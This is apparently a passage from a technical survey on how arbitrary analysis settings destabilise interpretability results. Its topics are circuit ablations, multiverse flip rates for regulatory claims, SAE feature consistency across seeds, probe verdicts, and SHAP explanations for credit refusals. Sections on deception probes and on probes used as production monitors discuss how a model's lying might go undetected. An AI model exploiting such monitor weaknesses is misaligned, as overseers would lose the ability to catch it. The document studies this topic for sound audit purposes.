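| What to ablate | A component's whole output, a single edge, or a complete path from input to output |
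| Replacement signal | Zero, the mean, the signal from another prompt, or noise |
| Word positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Put corrupted signals into a normal run, or normal signals into a corrupted run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

These options give 384 combinations, though there are often too many complete paths to ablate in practice. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination.

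They then retested the 26-head IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. To get this figure, they had ablated all heads outside the circuit with mean ablation, and the circuit's own heads at word positions where the circuit does not use them. Miller and colleagues varied three of these choices:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the median score well above 100%, which means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The original test was a lenient one, because ablating whole heads keeps connections between the circuit's heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.
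- Interchange ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating everything outside the circuit at all word positions, and leaving the circuit's own heads intact throughout, also changed the score, and it was consistently lower.

Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit, and might have included different edges, if they had seen some of these other scores.

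The second circuit completes Python documentation in a small model that has only attention heads. When its discoverers tested it with interchange ablation of whole heads, it gave the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with interchange ablation. Its score fell when they kept its components active only at the word positions given in its description. They infer that significant computation in the circuit happens at positions the description leaves out.

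A third case shows how the type of ablation can have such a large effect. Pythia-2.8B can recall whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model removes the athlete's identity, so accuracy falls to chance, about a third. Interchange ablation substitutes the signal from an athlete in a different sport, so the model outputs that sport and is never right. The circuit for this task also scored 0% under interchange ablation, but far higher under mean ablation.

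Miller and colleagues conclude from such results that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Interchange ablation replaces this signal with an identical one and has no effect, while zero ablation destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, as zero ablation requires, but had searched with interchange ablation, so all three of their search methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used interchange ablation both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and had all three methods search over edges,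 each method found the circuit exactly.

Asking a precise question can settle some choices, such as whether to use zero or mean ablation on IOI. But Miller and colleagues think that often no method is clearly correct, and then an auditor needs to know how much the conclusion depends on the choice. Their experiments cannot fully measure this, because they mostly retested existing circuits and did not repeat the search under each combination of settings.

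### How a multiverse analysis works

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by applying it to a published claim from psychology. The original researchers had reported that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single or in a relationship (p = 0.012). In preparing the data, they had made five decisions that could reasonably have gone differently, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. The alternatives give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 are inconsistent. Steegen and colleagues ran the analysis on the other 120.

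Seven of the 120 combinations (6%) gave a significant result, about what one would expect on average if there were no effect. In a second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations (42%) were significant, and the result depended heavily on one ambiguous answer in the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". Some combinations counted women who gave this answer as single, some counted them as being in a relationship, and some left them out. So a multiverse analysis can also show which decision needs better justification or measurement.

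Steegen and colleagues point out that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the data, stops them from picking the settings that give the best result but does not show what other reasonable settings would have given. Likewise, an auditor who commits to one threshold and one metric beforehand does not learn whether other reasonable choices would have changed the result.

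Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a related procedure in *Specification Curve*. The analyst identifies all specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, displays their results side by side, and then tests them jointly. The hard part is deciding which specifications are justified. In *Multicurious*, a guide to these methods, Short and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can often defend their choices but seldom have a strong theoretical reason for them. Much circuit discovery also relies on choices that can be defended but lack a strong theoretical reason.

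### From circuits to regulatory statements

A single-author preprint from August 2026 applies the design to circuit discovery. Its question is whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same statement in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

The author preregistered a grid of seven kinds of setting, including the metric and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. All the circuit searches used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The full grid has 15,840 specifications, and 7,561 of them produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a structured statement about features such as its layers and size. The same circuit always gives the same statement, so any disagreement comes from the circuits, not from how someone described them.

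The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims. If N specifications produce a claim and n_c of them produce claim c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all claims c

Suppose ten specifications give "early layers" five times, "late layers" three times and "middle layers" twice. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. Two analysts who picked two different specifications at random would disagree 69% of the time, even though half of the specifications give the same claim.

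The flip rate also depends on how finely the program divides the claims. If it combined "middle" and "late" into one category, the same ten circuits would give two claims with five specifications each, and F would fall to 0.56.

In the August 2026 study, the flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The most common claim, that the behaviour is in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications that produced a claim. The second most common, that it is in late layers, came from 28.5%. These two claims contradict each other, and about 23% of all pairs of specifications contain one of each. Such pairs account for nearly a third of the flips.

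A regulator would not solve this by prescribing a single setting. The metric had the largest effect of the seven settings, but fixing it still left a flip rate of 59.4%, and fixing any other would have helped less.

### The effect of circuit size

Circuit size, which was not one of the seven settings, mattered more than any of them. A threshold rule determined the size of each circuit, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When the author compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.1%. This was still above the limit the author had set in advance, but it means that much of the original rate came from comparing small circuits with large ones.

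The author also calculated flip rates for random circuits of each size:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
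| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

For circuits of up to 200 edges, claims based on discovered circuits were more consistent than claims based on random ones. The searches therefore had something in common, which could be real information about the model or a bias.

The order reverses from 500 to 2,000 edges. Random circuits of this size all led to the same claim, probably because a large random sample of edges has about the same mix of layers as the whole graph. Discovered circuits of the same size still led to different claims about half the time. Random scatter would have produced agreement, so the different settings must have pulled the circuits towards different parts of the model.

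At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, all discovered circuits of a given size led to the same claim. This agreement is weak evidence that the claim is informative, because random circuits of those sizes also agreed with each other. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains nearly a third of the model's connections, so its general description has little room to vary.

These large circuits also lower the average. Of the pairs of equal-sized circuits, 53% are pairs of 10-edge circuits, which disagreed 45% of the time, and 36% are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagreed. Excluding the two largest sizes raises the average to about 45%. An auditor who works with circuits small enough to explain should expect a figure closer to 45% than to 27%.

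The median Jaccard overlap between circuits was 4%, which the author describes as nearly disjoint. But differences in size limit how much two circuits can overlap. For a 10-edge and a 10,000-edge circuit, the maximum is 0.1%. Given the sizes in the table, 47% of all pairs could not exceed 4% whatever edges they contained. If the median covers all pairs, it is therefore very weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size share edges.

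### Whether the circuits behave differently

Low overlap could be harmless if all the circuits did the same thing, as in the phantom specialisation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in copying tasks. To test this, the author checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. The pairs agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that one circuit was right on a prompt therefore barely helped predict whether another would be.

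The author concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism described in different ways, but the evidence for this is poor for the smallest circuits. At the lower end of the size range, average accuracy was as low as 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Two circuits with chance accuracy will have a kappa near zero, but that only shows that neither performs the task. An ordinary faithfulness check should reject such circuits. A third of all the claims came from circuits with 10 edges.

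The results for larger circuits are harder to dismiss, because accuracy rose to 95% with size but kappa never exceeded 0.047. Even among accurate circuits, the prompts one circuit failed on were largely unrelated to those another failed on, which we would not expect if the circuits were interchangeable copies of one mechanism. Only a test of whether they agree under intervention could settle whether they share a mechanism, since two circuits can use the same method and still make different mistakes when the two names have close scores.

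The author had also predicted that claims would differ more often than behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points. Overall, the gap was 33 points (73.2% for claims against 39.7% for behaviour). But at fixed size, the gap was below 10 points for six of the ten sizes, and for five of those six, behaviour differed more often than claims. The author warns that giving only the overall figure would be misleading. The comparison is also uneven, because two independent circuits with equal accuracy can't disagree on more than half of all right-or-wrong verdicts, while claims with many categories can differ in nearly every pair.

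### The filability rule

The preprint proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file:

1. List the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the program that turns circuits into claims. It must be deterministic, so it can't be a language model.
3. Run the specifications and calculate π\*, the share that gives the commonest claim, along with the flip rate.
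4. Accept the claim at tolerance α if π\* ≥ 1 − α.
5. Report both figures, the share of specifications discarded under each option, and a breakdown of any pooled result.

With α at 0.1, the most common claim must come from at least 90% of specifications. Two specifications chosen at random will then both produce that claim at least 81% of the time, so the flip rate can't exceed 19%. The IOI claim came from 41.1% of specifications, so it would pass only if the regulator accepted an α of 0.59 or more.

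Even with the size fixed, claims about small circuits would be unstable. If a share p of specifications produces a claim, two specifications chosen at random agree with probability at least p². So p can be at most √(1 − F), where F is the flip rate. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the lowest flip rate was 34%, at 20 edges, so even at that size no claim can have come from more than about 81% of specifications.

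The rule suits a regulator because it doesn't require them to decide which metric or threshold is correct. The company has to list the reasonable options and report how far they agree. But the rule measures only agreement, so a company that always used 10,000 edges would pass with a share of 100%, and random circuits of that size would pass too. Vague claims also pass easily, since "the behaviour involves attention heads" would probably hold for almost any IOI circuit. The rule therefore also needs at least a faithfulness test for each circuit and a comparison with random circuits to check that the claim could have failed.

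The compute required may also be a problem. The author says the measurement takes little compared with the sweep that produced the circuits, but a company that would otherwise run one search would have to run that whole sweep. It could reduce the compute by sampling specifications at random. With 200 specifications and a true share of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a claim with a share of 41% but not to distinguish 89% from 91%.

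Researchers who developed multiverse analysis would be wary of such a cut-off. Steegen and colleagues write that their method neither implies a threshold for robustness nor reduces the evidence to a single value. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one. But a result's frequency depends on which options the analyst lists. Suppose one metric always gives "early layers" and another always gives "late layers". With one version of each, each result has a 50% share. If the company lists five slight variants of the first metric, the share of "early layers" rises to 83% without any new evidence about the model.

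Rohrer and colleagues describe an alternative that treats every result from a justified specification as possible, even if it occurs only once. For the IOI circuits, an auditor would then report that the evidence is compatible with both early and late layers. This approach is harder to manipulate by adding variants, but one poorly chosen specification can block a claim that all the others support.

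### Which settings belong in the grid

A multiverse analysis exaggerates disagreement if its specifications answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite projects in which many teams analysed the same data, and the results varied much less once critics kept only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question. If the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, a grid that mixes ablation types has the same weakness, and some of its flips are between correct answers to different questions.

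This objection can explain only part of the 73.2% flip rate. Fixing the ablation type alone would still have left a rate of at least 59.4%, because the metric had the largest effect of any single setting. Fixing several settings together could lower the rate much further, so a regulator who specified the question precisely, including what information to ablate and how small the circuit should be, might see much more agreement than the 73.2% suggests.

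Varying the prompts raises a similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, so a grid that varies the template would mix real differences in the model's processing with disagreement between analysts. They suggest that how closely the circuits agree across templates could indicate how much confidence to place in an intervention on the model. It would make sense for an audit to report variation across templates separately from the flip rate.

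A grid can also leave out defensible options. The August 2026 study omits optimal ablation, a newer way of choosing the replacement signal, because the software does not support it. Adding searches with optimal ablation would lower the measured flip rate if they all gave the most common claim, so the omission does not justify the author's description of that rate as a lower bound.

Some of the variation between real analysts may come from choices nobody thinks to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which many teams independently analysed the same data. The choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and about 95% remained unexplained. The unexplained share is probably smaller for circuit searches, which are more automated than social science. But a flip rate from a grid covers only analysts who choose from the listed options.

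### Missing specifications and the planned replication

More than half of the specifications in the grid (52.3%) produced no claim. One of the seven search objectives in the software's documentation did not run on the software's own standard task. The losses were uneven across metrics, so some metrics have more weight in the results than others. The author had set the discard rule in advance and did not repair any specifications that failed.

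The 8,279 missing specifications could change the flip rate considerably, but they could not raise support for the early-layer claim to 90%. Even if all of them had favored early layers, the share of specifications supporting the claim would have risen only from 41% to 72%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds beyond one small model and one task. Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits changed with the settings, on three tasks and in three models, so the instability is probably not limited to IOI in GPT-2 small. But they compared circuits rather than regulatory claims, so their results can't show whether the flip rate would be similar elsewhere. According to the preprint, the rate could be higher or lower in larger models, which have more layers and components where circuits can differ.

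The author has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, with a grid of 924 cells and three random seeds instead of five. The plan specifies what would count as confirming or refuting the result. According to the preprint, this replication has not yet been run, and a test on a second task has only been designed. Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so even a successful replication would not show how often claims flip in the much larger models that companies would have to document.

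## Repeat-run evidence on feature dictionaries, probes and feature attributions

Trained feature dictionaries, probes and feature attributions also give results that depend on arbitrary settings. Probes are small classifiers fit to a model's internal signals, and feature attributions are calculations of how much each input contributed to a decision.

| Tool | Output | Nuisance and sampling choices | Defensible choices |
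|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of features | Random starting values | Number of features, how many are active at once |
| Probe | A verdict on each text, and a direction inside the model | Batch size, numerical precision, sample of training examples | Layer, training method, training prompts |
| LIME or SHAP | A ranking of the inputs behind one decision | Which random alterations or comparison cases the program draws | Comparison population, how inputs are encoded |

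Some of these outputs affect people directly. A probe may flag a user's request as misuse, and a bank may give a ranking of inputs as its reason for refusing a loan.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reproduce a model's activations (the lists of numbers its components produce) using a large set of units called latents. Only a few latents can be active at once, so each tends to specialise in one pattern, such as legal citations. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it switches on, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Analysts treat the latents as a dictionary of the model's features.

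Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Because latents are numbered arbitrarily, Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

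By this standard the dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, a Jaccard overlap of 0.27. This is far above chance, because random vectors with this many dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another dictionary responded to fragments of words. An auditor who finds no feature for a behaviour in one dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

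Agreement between published dictionaries can also be misleading. DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, was initialized with the same random seed. Features that match across that collection might match less well if the seeds differed.

### Average similarity and rare features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report the consistency of features as routinely as they report reconstruction error. They propose a measure called PW-MCC, which is the average similarity of matched features:

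PW-MCC = (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|, summed over the n matched pairs

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder vectors of pair i under the best one-to-one matching. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, reached about 0.80.

This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that 42% of latents were shared. If half of all pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but at most half of the latents would count as shared. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size, and smaller dictionaries tend to agree more. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC.

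Rare features were also much less stable than common ones. Features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would probably depend on the less stable features.

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem from the mathematics of sparse coding. Under certain conditions, two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with k active features must be the same, apart from the order and scaling of the features. The guarantee relies on a particular set of k·C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 examples, but their simulation of this case used 50,000. For 16,384 features with ten active, it is more than 10⁷⁰, so the theorem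 can't guarantee agreement for a dictionary of realistic size. Dictionaries can still agree without the required examples, as the simulated ones did.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that stable parts would make even such a division more useful. They accept that researchers can explore with features from a single run, but want measured consistency before anyone uses features to verify safety.

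### Different features in the same subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting values. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

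The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features were active less often, and the reconstruction still worsened much less. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. But the switching-off test measured the average effect over ordinary text, and a feature that governs a rare, dangerous behaviour would barely change that average.

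Many unstable features seem to be different descriptions of the same space within the model's activations. Suppose one seed finds three features along the axes (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and another finds (2,2,−1)/3, (2,−1,2)/3 and (−1,2,2)/3. No feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none counts as a match. Yet both sets can represent every point in the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that one dictionary's unstable features covered nearly the same space as another's. An auditor might therefore get a more reproducible result by reporting the space instead of the individual features, although a space is harder to describe in words.

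Repeat runs can also reveal a failure that is easy to miss when feature descriptions look plausible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatically generated descriptions of those features could still score well.

### More data and different training methods

In the GPT-2 experiment, longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

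Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) varied the amount of distinct data while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
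|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even at 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the same features. The shares of matched features may also be too high. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance and suggests that the runs started from the same random values. Without a second reference trained from another seed, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from having less data.

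Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiment, an older ReLU design had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss, but they had to train several SAEs first. They then pooled the features, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly.

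Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the instability to the encoder, which estimates all the feature strengths in a single pass. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for each activation before updating the dictionary. Across four vision and language settings, ConSDL dictionaries from different seeds were 17.6% more similar to each other than the average for six SAE designs, though the gain over the best of the six was smaller.

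In simulations with a known dictionary, Choi and colleagues found that agreement across seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true features (r = 0.90). But low agreement doesn't always mean that the true features are missing. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, SAEs with twice as many latents as there were true features matched them with a similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. The spare latents differed from run to run.

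### Probes can agree on the verdict and not on the direction

A probe uses a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a response is honest or deceptive. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a cut-off. The weights of a deception probe also define a direction, which researchers sometimes interpret as the model's representation of deception. Google has added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

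Retraining a probe often changes its direction but hardly changes its predictions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three methods to train probes that predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. At their best layers, the probes had balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, but the average similarity between the directions from any two methods was at most 0.30. Changing the training examples can have a similar effect. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different samples of 500 examples had an average similarity of 0.25. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on a maze task were 78% to 85% accurate, but their directions were unstable across seeds.

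*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives a reason for this in probes fitted by ordinary least squares. If the directions in the activations are uncorrelated, the weight on each is its covariance with the label divided by its variance. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance, as in this example:

| | Variance | Covariance, first sample | Covariance, second sample | Weight, first sample | Weight, second sample |
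|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real signal | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quiet noise | 0.0001 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 10 | −10 |

The two probes' weights point in almost opposite directions, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98. The signal typically has a value of 10 and the noise 0.01, so the signal contributes about 1 to each probe's score and the noise only about 0.1.

A probe whose direction is mostly noise is acceptable to someone who only needs its verdict, but not to someone who wants to remove deception from the model by deleting that direction. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduces the noise, but *Pretty Linear Liars* doesn't claim that it leads the probe to the direction the network uses.

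### How often a probe's verdict changes

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and spam messages from the activations of three language models. He then varied the batch size and numerical precision used to run the models and measured how many verdicts changed. When the probes read only the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At that rate, a monitor checking a million prompts a day would reverse about 760 verdicts, mostly on borderline cases.

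Probe verdicts changed between runs much more often when the probes read text that the model had generated. Rounding differences sometimes made the model choose a different word, and the text of the two runs differed from then on. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of these cases, compared with at most 0.15% where the words stayed the same. The higher rate therefore came from changes in the probe's input rather than from the probe itself.

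Khatri also found that comparing overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because two runs can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, as with circuits.

He did not vary the seed used to train the probes. The seed should matter little for a linear probe fitted by regularised logistic regression if training runs to completion, because only one set of weights is best. Probes with hidden layers are not guaranteed to have a single best set of weights.

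### Deception probes depend on the training prompts

The choice of training prompts matters much more for deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each learned to distinguish the model's activations under an honest instruction ("Pretend you are an honest person…") from those under a deceptive one, with the same factual statement as the response in both cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

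| Setting varied | Share of variation in AUC, Gemma 2 9B | Share, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements used in training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Words included from the response | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on which options were tested. The Gemma comparison, for example, covered only three layers, so it doesn't show that every layer would work.

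The choice of instruction pair can greatly affect how well a probe detects a particular type of deception. On a test in which a model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the standard pair gave an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a pair written about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair after seeing the test results, so 0.697 is an upper estimate of what a developer would achieve by choosing a pair in advance. Still, two competent developers could deploy "deception probes" that rank the same responses very differently.

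Deception probes can look stable when they are tested only on familiar data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.998 across model sizes, with little sensitivity to layer or regularisation. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, they also got AUCs of at least 0.993 for nine of their ten datasets. A developer who varies the settings but not the type of deception could therefore conclude that a probe is stable when it would fail on a type absent from its training data.

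### Two reasons for the same refusal

Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to one decision. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP calculates how much the prediction changes on average when each input is added to different combinations of the others. The model can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills them in from a background dataset of other cases.

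In the United States, lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons. Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.03 times the loan minus 0.04 times the applicant's savings, both in thousands of dollars. For a linear model like this, SHAP's value for an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. An applicant with $1,000 in savings asks for $12,000, and the lender draws two random background samples:

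| Background | Average loan | Average savings | Contribution of loan | Contribution of savings | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8,500 | $3,200 | 0.105 | 0.088 | Loan too large |
| Second | $9,500 | $3,600 | 0.075 | 0.104 | Savings too low |

The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, but one letter suggests that she should borrow less and the other that she should save more.

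In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe an applicant in German credit data whom a model refused with high confidence. One SHAP run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, and another gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The dataset has 16 inputs, so two sets of three chosen at random would have no overlap about half the time.

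Besides the background sample, the program's choice of input combinations could have affected the result. It tried at most 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations possible with 16 inputs.

Hwang and colleagues chose this applicant as an illustration, but they also found substantial disagreement between runs across four datasets and several types of model, using 100 background cases per run. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. Measures based on the size of the scores often missed the disagreement, because a tiny change in scores can reverse the order of two nearly equal reasons. Summarising the background data as a few cluster averages made repeat runs agree more, but the resulting explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

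Earlier research focused on disagreement between methods, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP shared only six of their top ten features on the German credit data. Slack and colleagues proposed reporting a range for each score, but Hwang and colleagues point out that Slack's team did not evaluate changes in ranking.

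Some reasons for a credit decision keep a more consistent rank between runs than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the SHAP rankings partly reflected how well each variable predicts default. It advises lenders to be careful about giving customers or regulators a top-ranked reason whose rank varies widely between runs.

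### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender may prefer some reasons to others, for example because an applicant is less likely to contest them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt and colleagues, argues that explanations are unreliable when the party providing them has such an interest. There is no single correct explanation to check against, so the provider can produce one that the applicant or an examiner can't contest. A lender can do this by rerunning the explanation method, without an elaborate attack on it. If a convenient reason comes first in 20% of SHAP runs, a lender who tries ten runs has an 89% chance of getting it at least once.

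A regulator could remove this freedom by prescribing the background population and requiring an exact calculation, which is feasible for 16 inputs. Hwang and colleagues note that SHAP values are unique once the analyst has specified how to fill in missing inputs. But the regulator would have to decide whether to compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones, which would answer different questions.

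Fixing the SHAP settings prevents the easiest form of manipulation, but the lender could still influence the explanations through choices made in earlier steps. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that just grouping ages into bands can change the explanations. The lender could also choose among several equally accurate models whose explanations differ.

### When a stable prediction is enough

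Whether an unstable internal description matters depends on how people use the tool. A probe used as a monitor only has to classify correctly, so its direction can vary between runs. SAEs with different features can all reconstruct activations well, but this doesn't help an auditor who has to name the feature responsible for a behaviour.

A broader conclusion might sometimes hold even when the features change. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs with different seeds on each of several networks that solve physics equations, and the matched features had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Its finding about how concentrated the causally important features are was stable across seeds of the physics networks, which doesn't show that it would be stable across seeds of the SAEs. A direct test would repeat the causal analysis with each of the three SAEs for the same network.

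A stable prediction doesn't show that SHAP's explanation of it is stable. SHAP runs after the model has made its decision and can't change it, so an applicant's refusal would stay the same even if every run gave a different reason. The applicant needs the reason to be stable because she will act on it or contest it.

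## Methods that guarantee or improve stability, and what they cover

Researchers have begun to publish methods that make circuits more stable, and some come with a proof. Each method covers only certain choices and leaves the rest to the analyst, so a circuit can have a guarantee and still depend on the visiting order. An auditor therefore needs to know which changes a guarantee covers.

### Voting over random parts of the dataset

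Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with circuits that change when the analyst adds, removes or swaps a few examples. Their method can be wrapped around any search program:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples and record which components it puts in the circuit.
3. Repeat these two steps many times (1,000 in their experiments).
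4. Certify a component as "in" if the votes show that the search includes it with a probability above τ, and as "out" if they show that the search excludes it with a probability above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit consists of the components certified as in.

In the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. Each class had 50 images, so a typical run used about 20. The model had 3,840 candidate neurons, and the method allows a total error probability of 0.1% across all of them. Under these settings, a neuron needs at least 982 of the 1,000 votes:

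| Neuron | Runs that include it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | In |
| B | 970 | Abstain: the true probability could still be 0.95 or less |
| C | 620 | Abstain: a majority, but far below 95% |
| D | 5 | Out |

The certificate covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1.

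To derive the formula, suppose the analyst substitutes r examples. A random deletion removes all r of them with probability pʳ, in which case the search runs on the same data as before. The inclusion probability can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it stays above 0.5 as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which rearranges to the formula.

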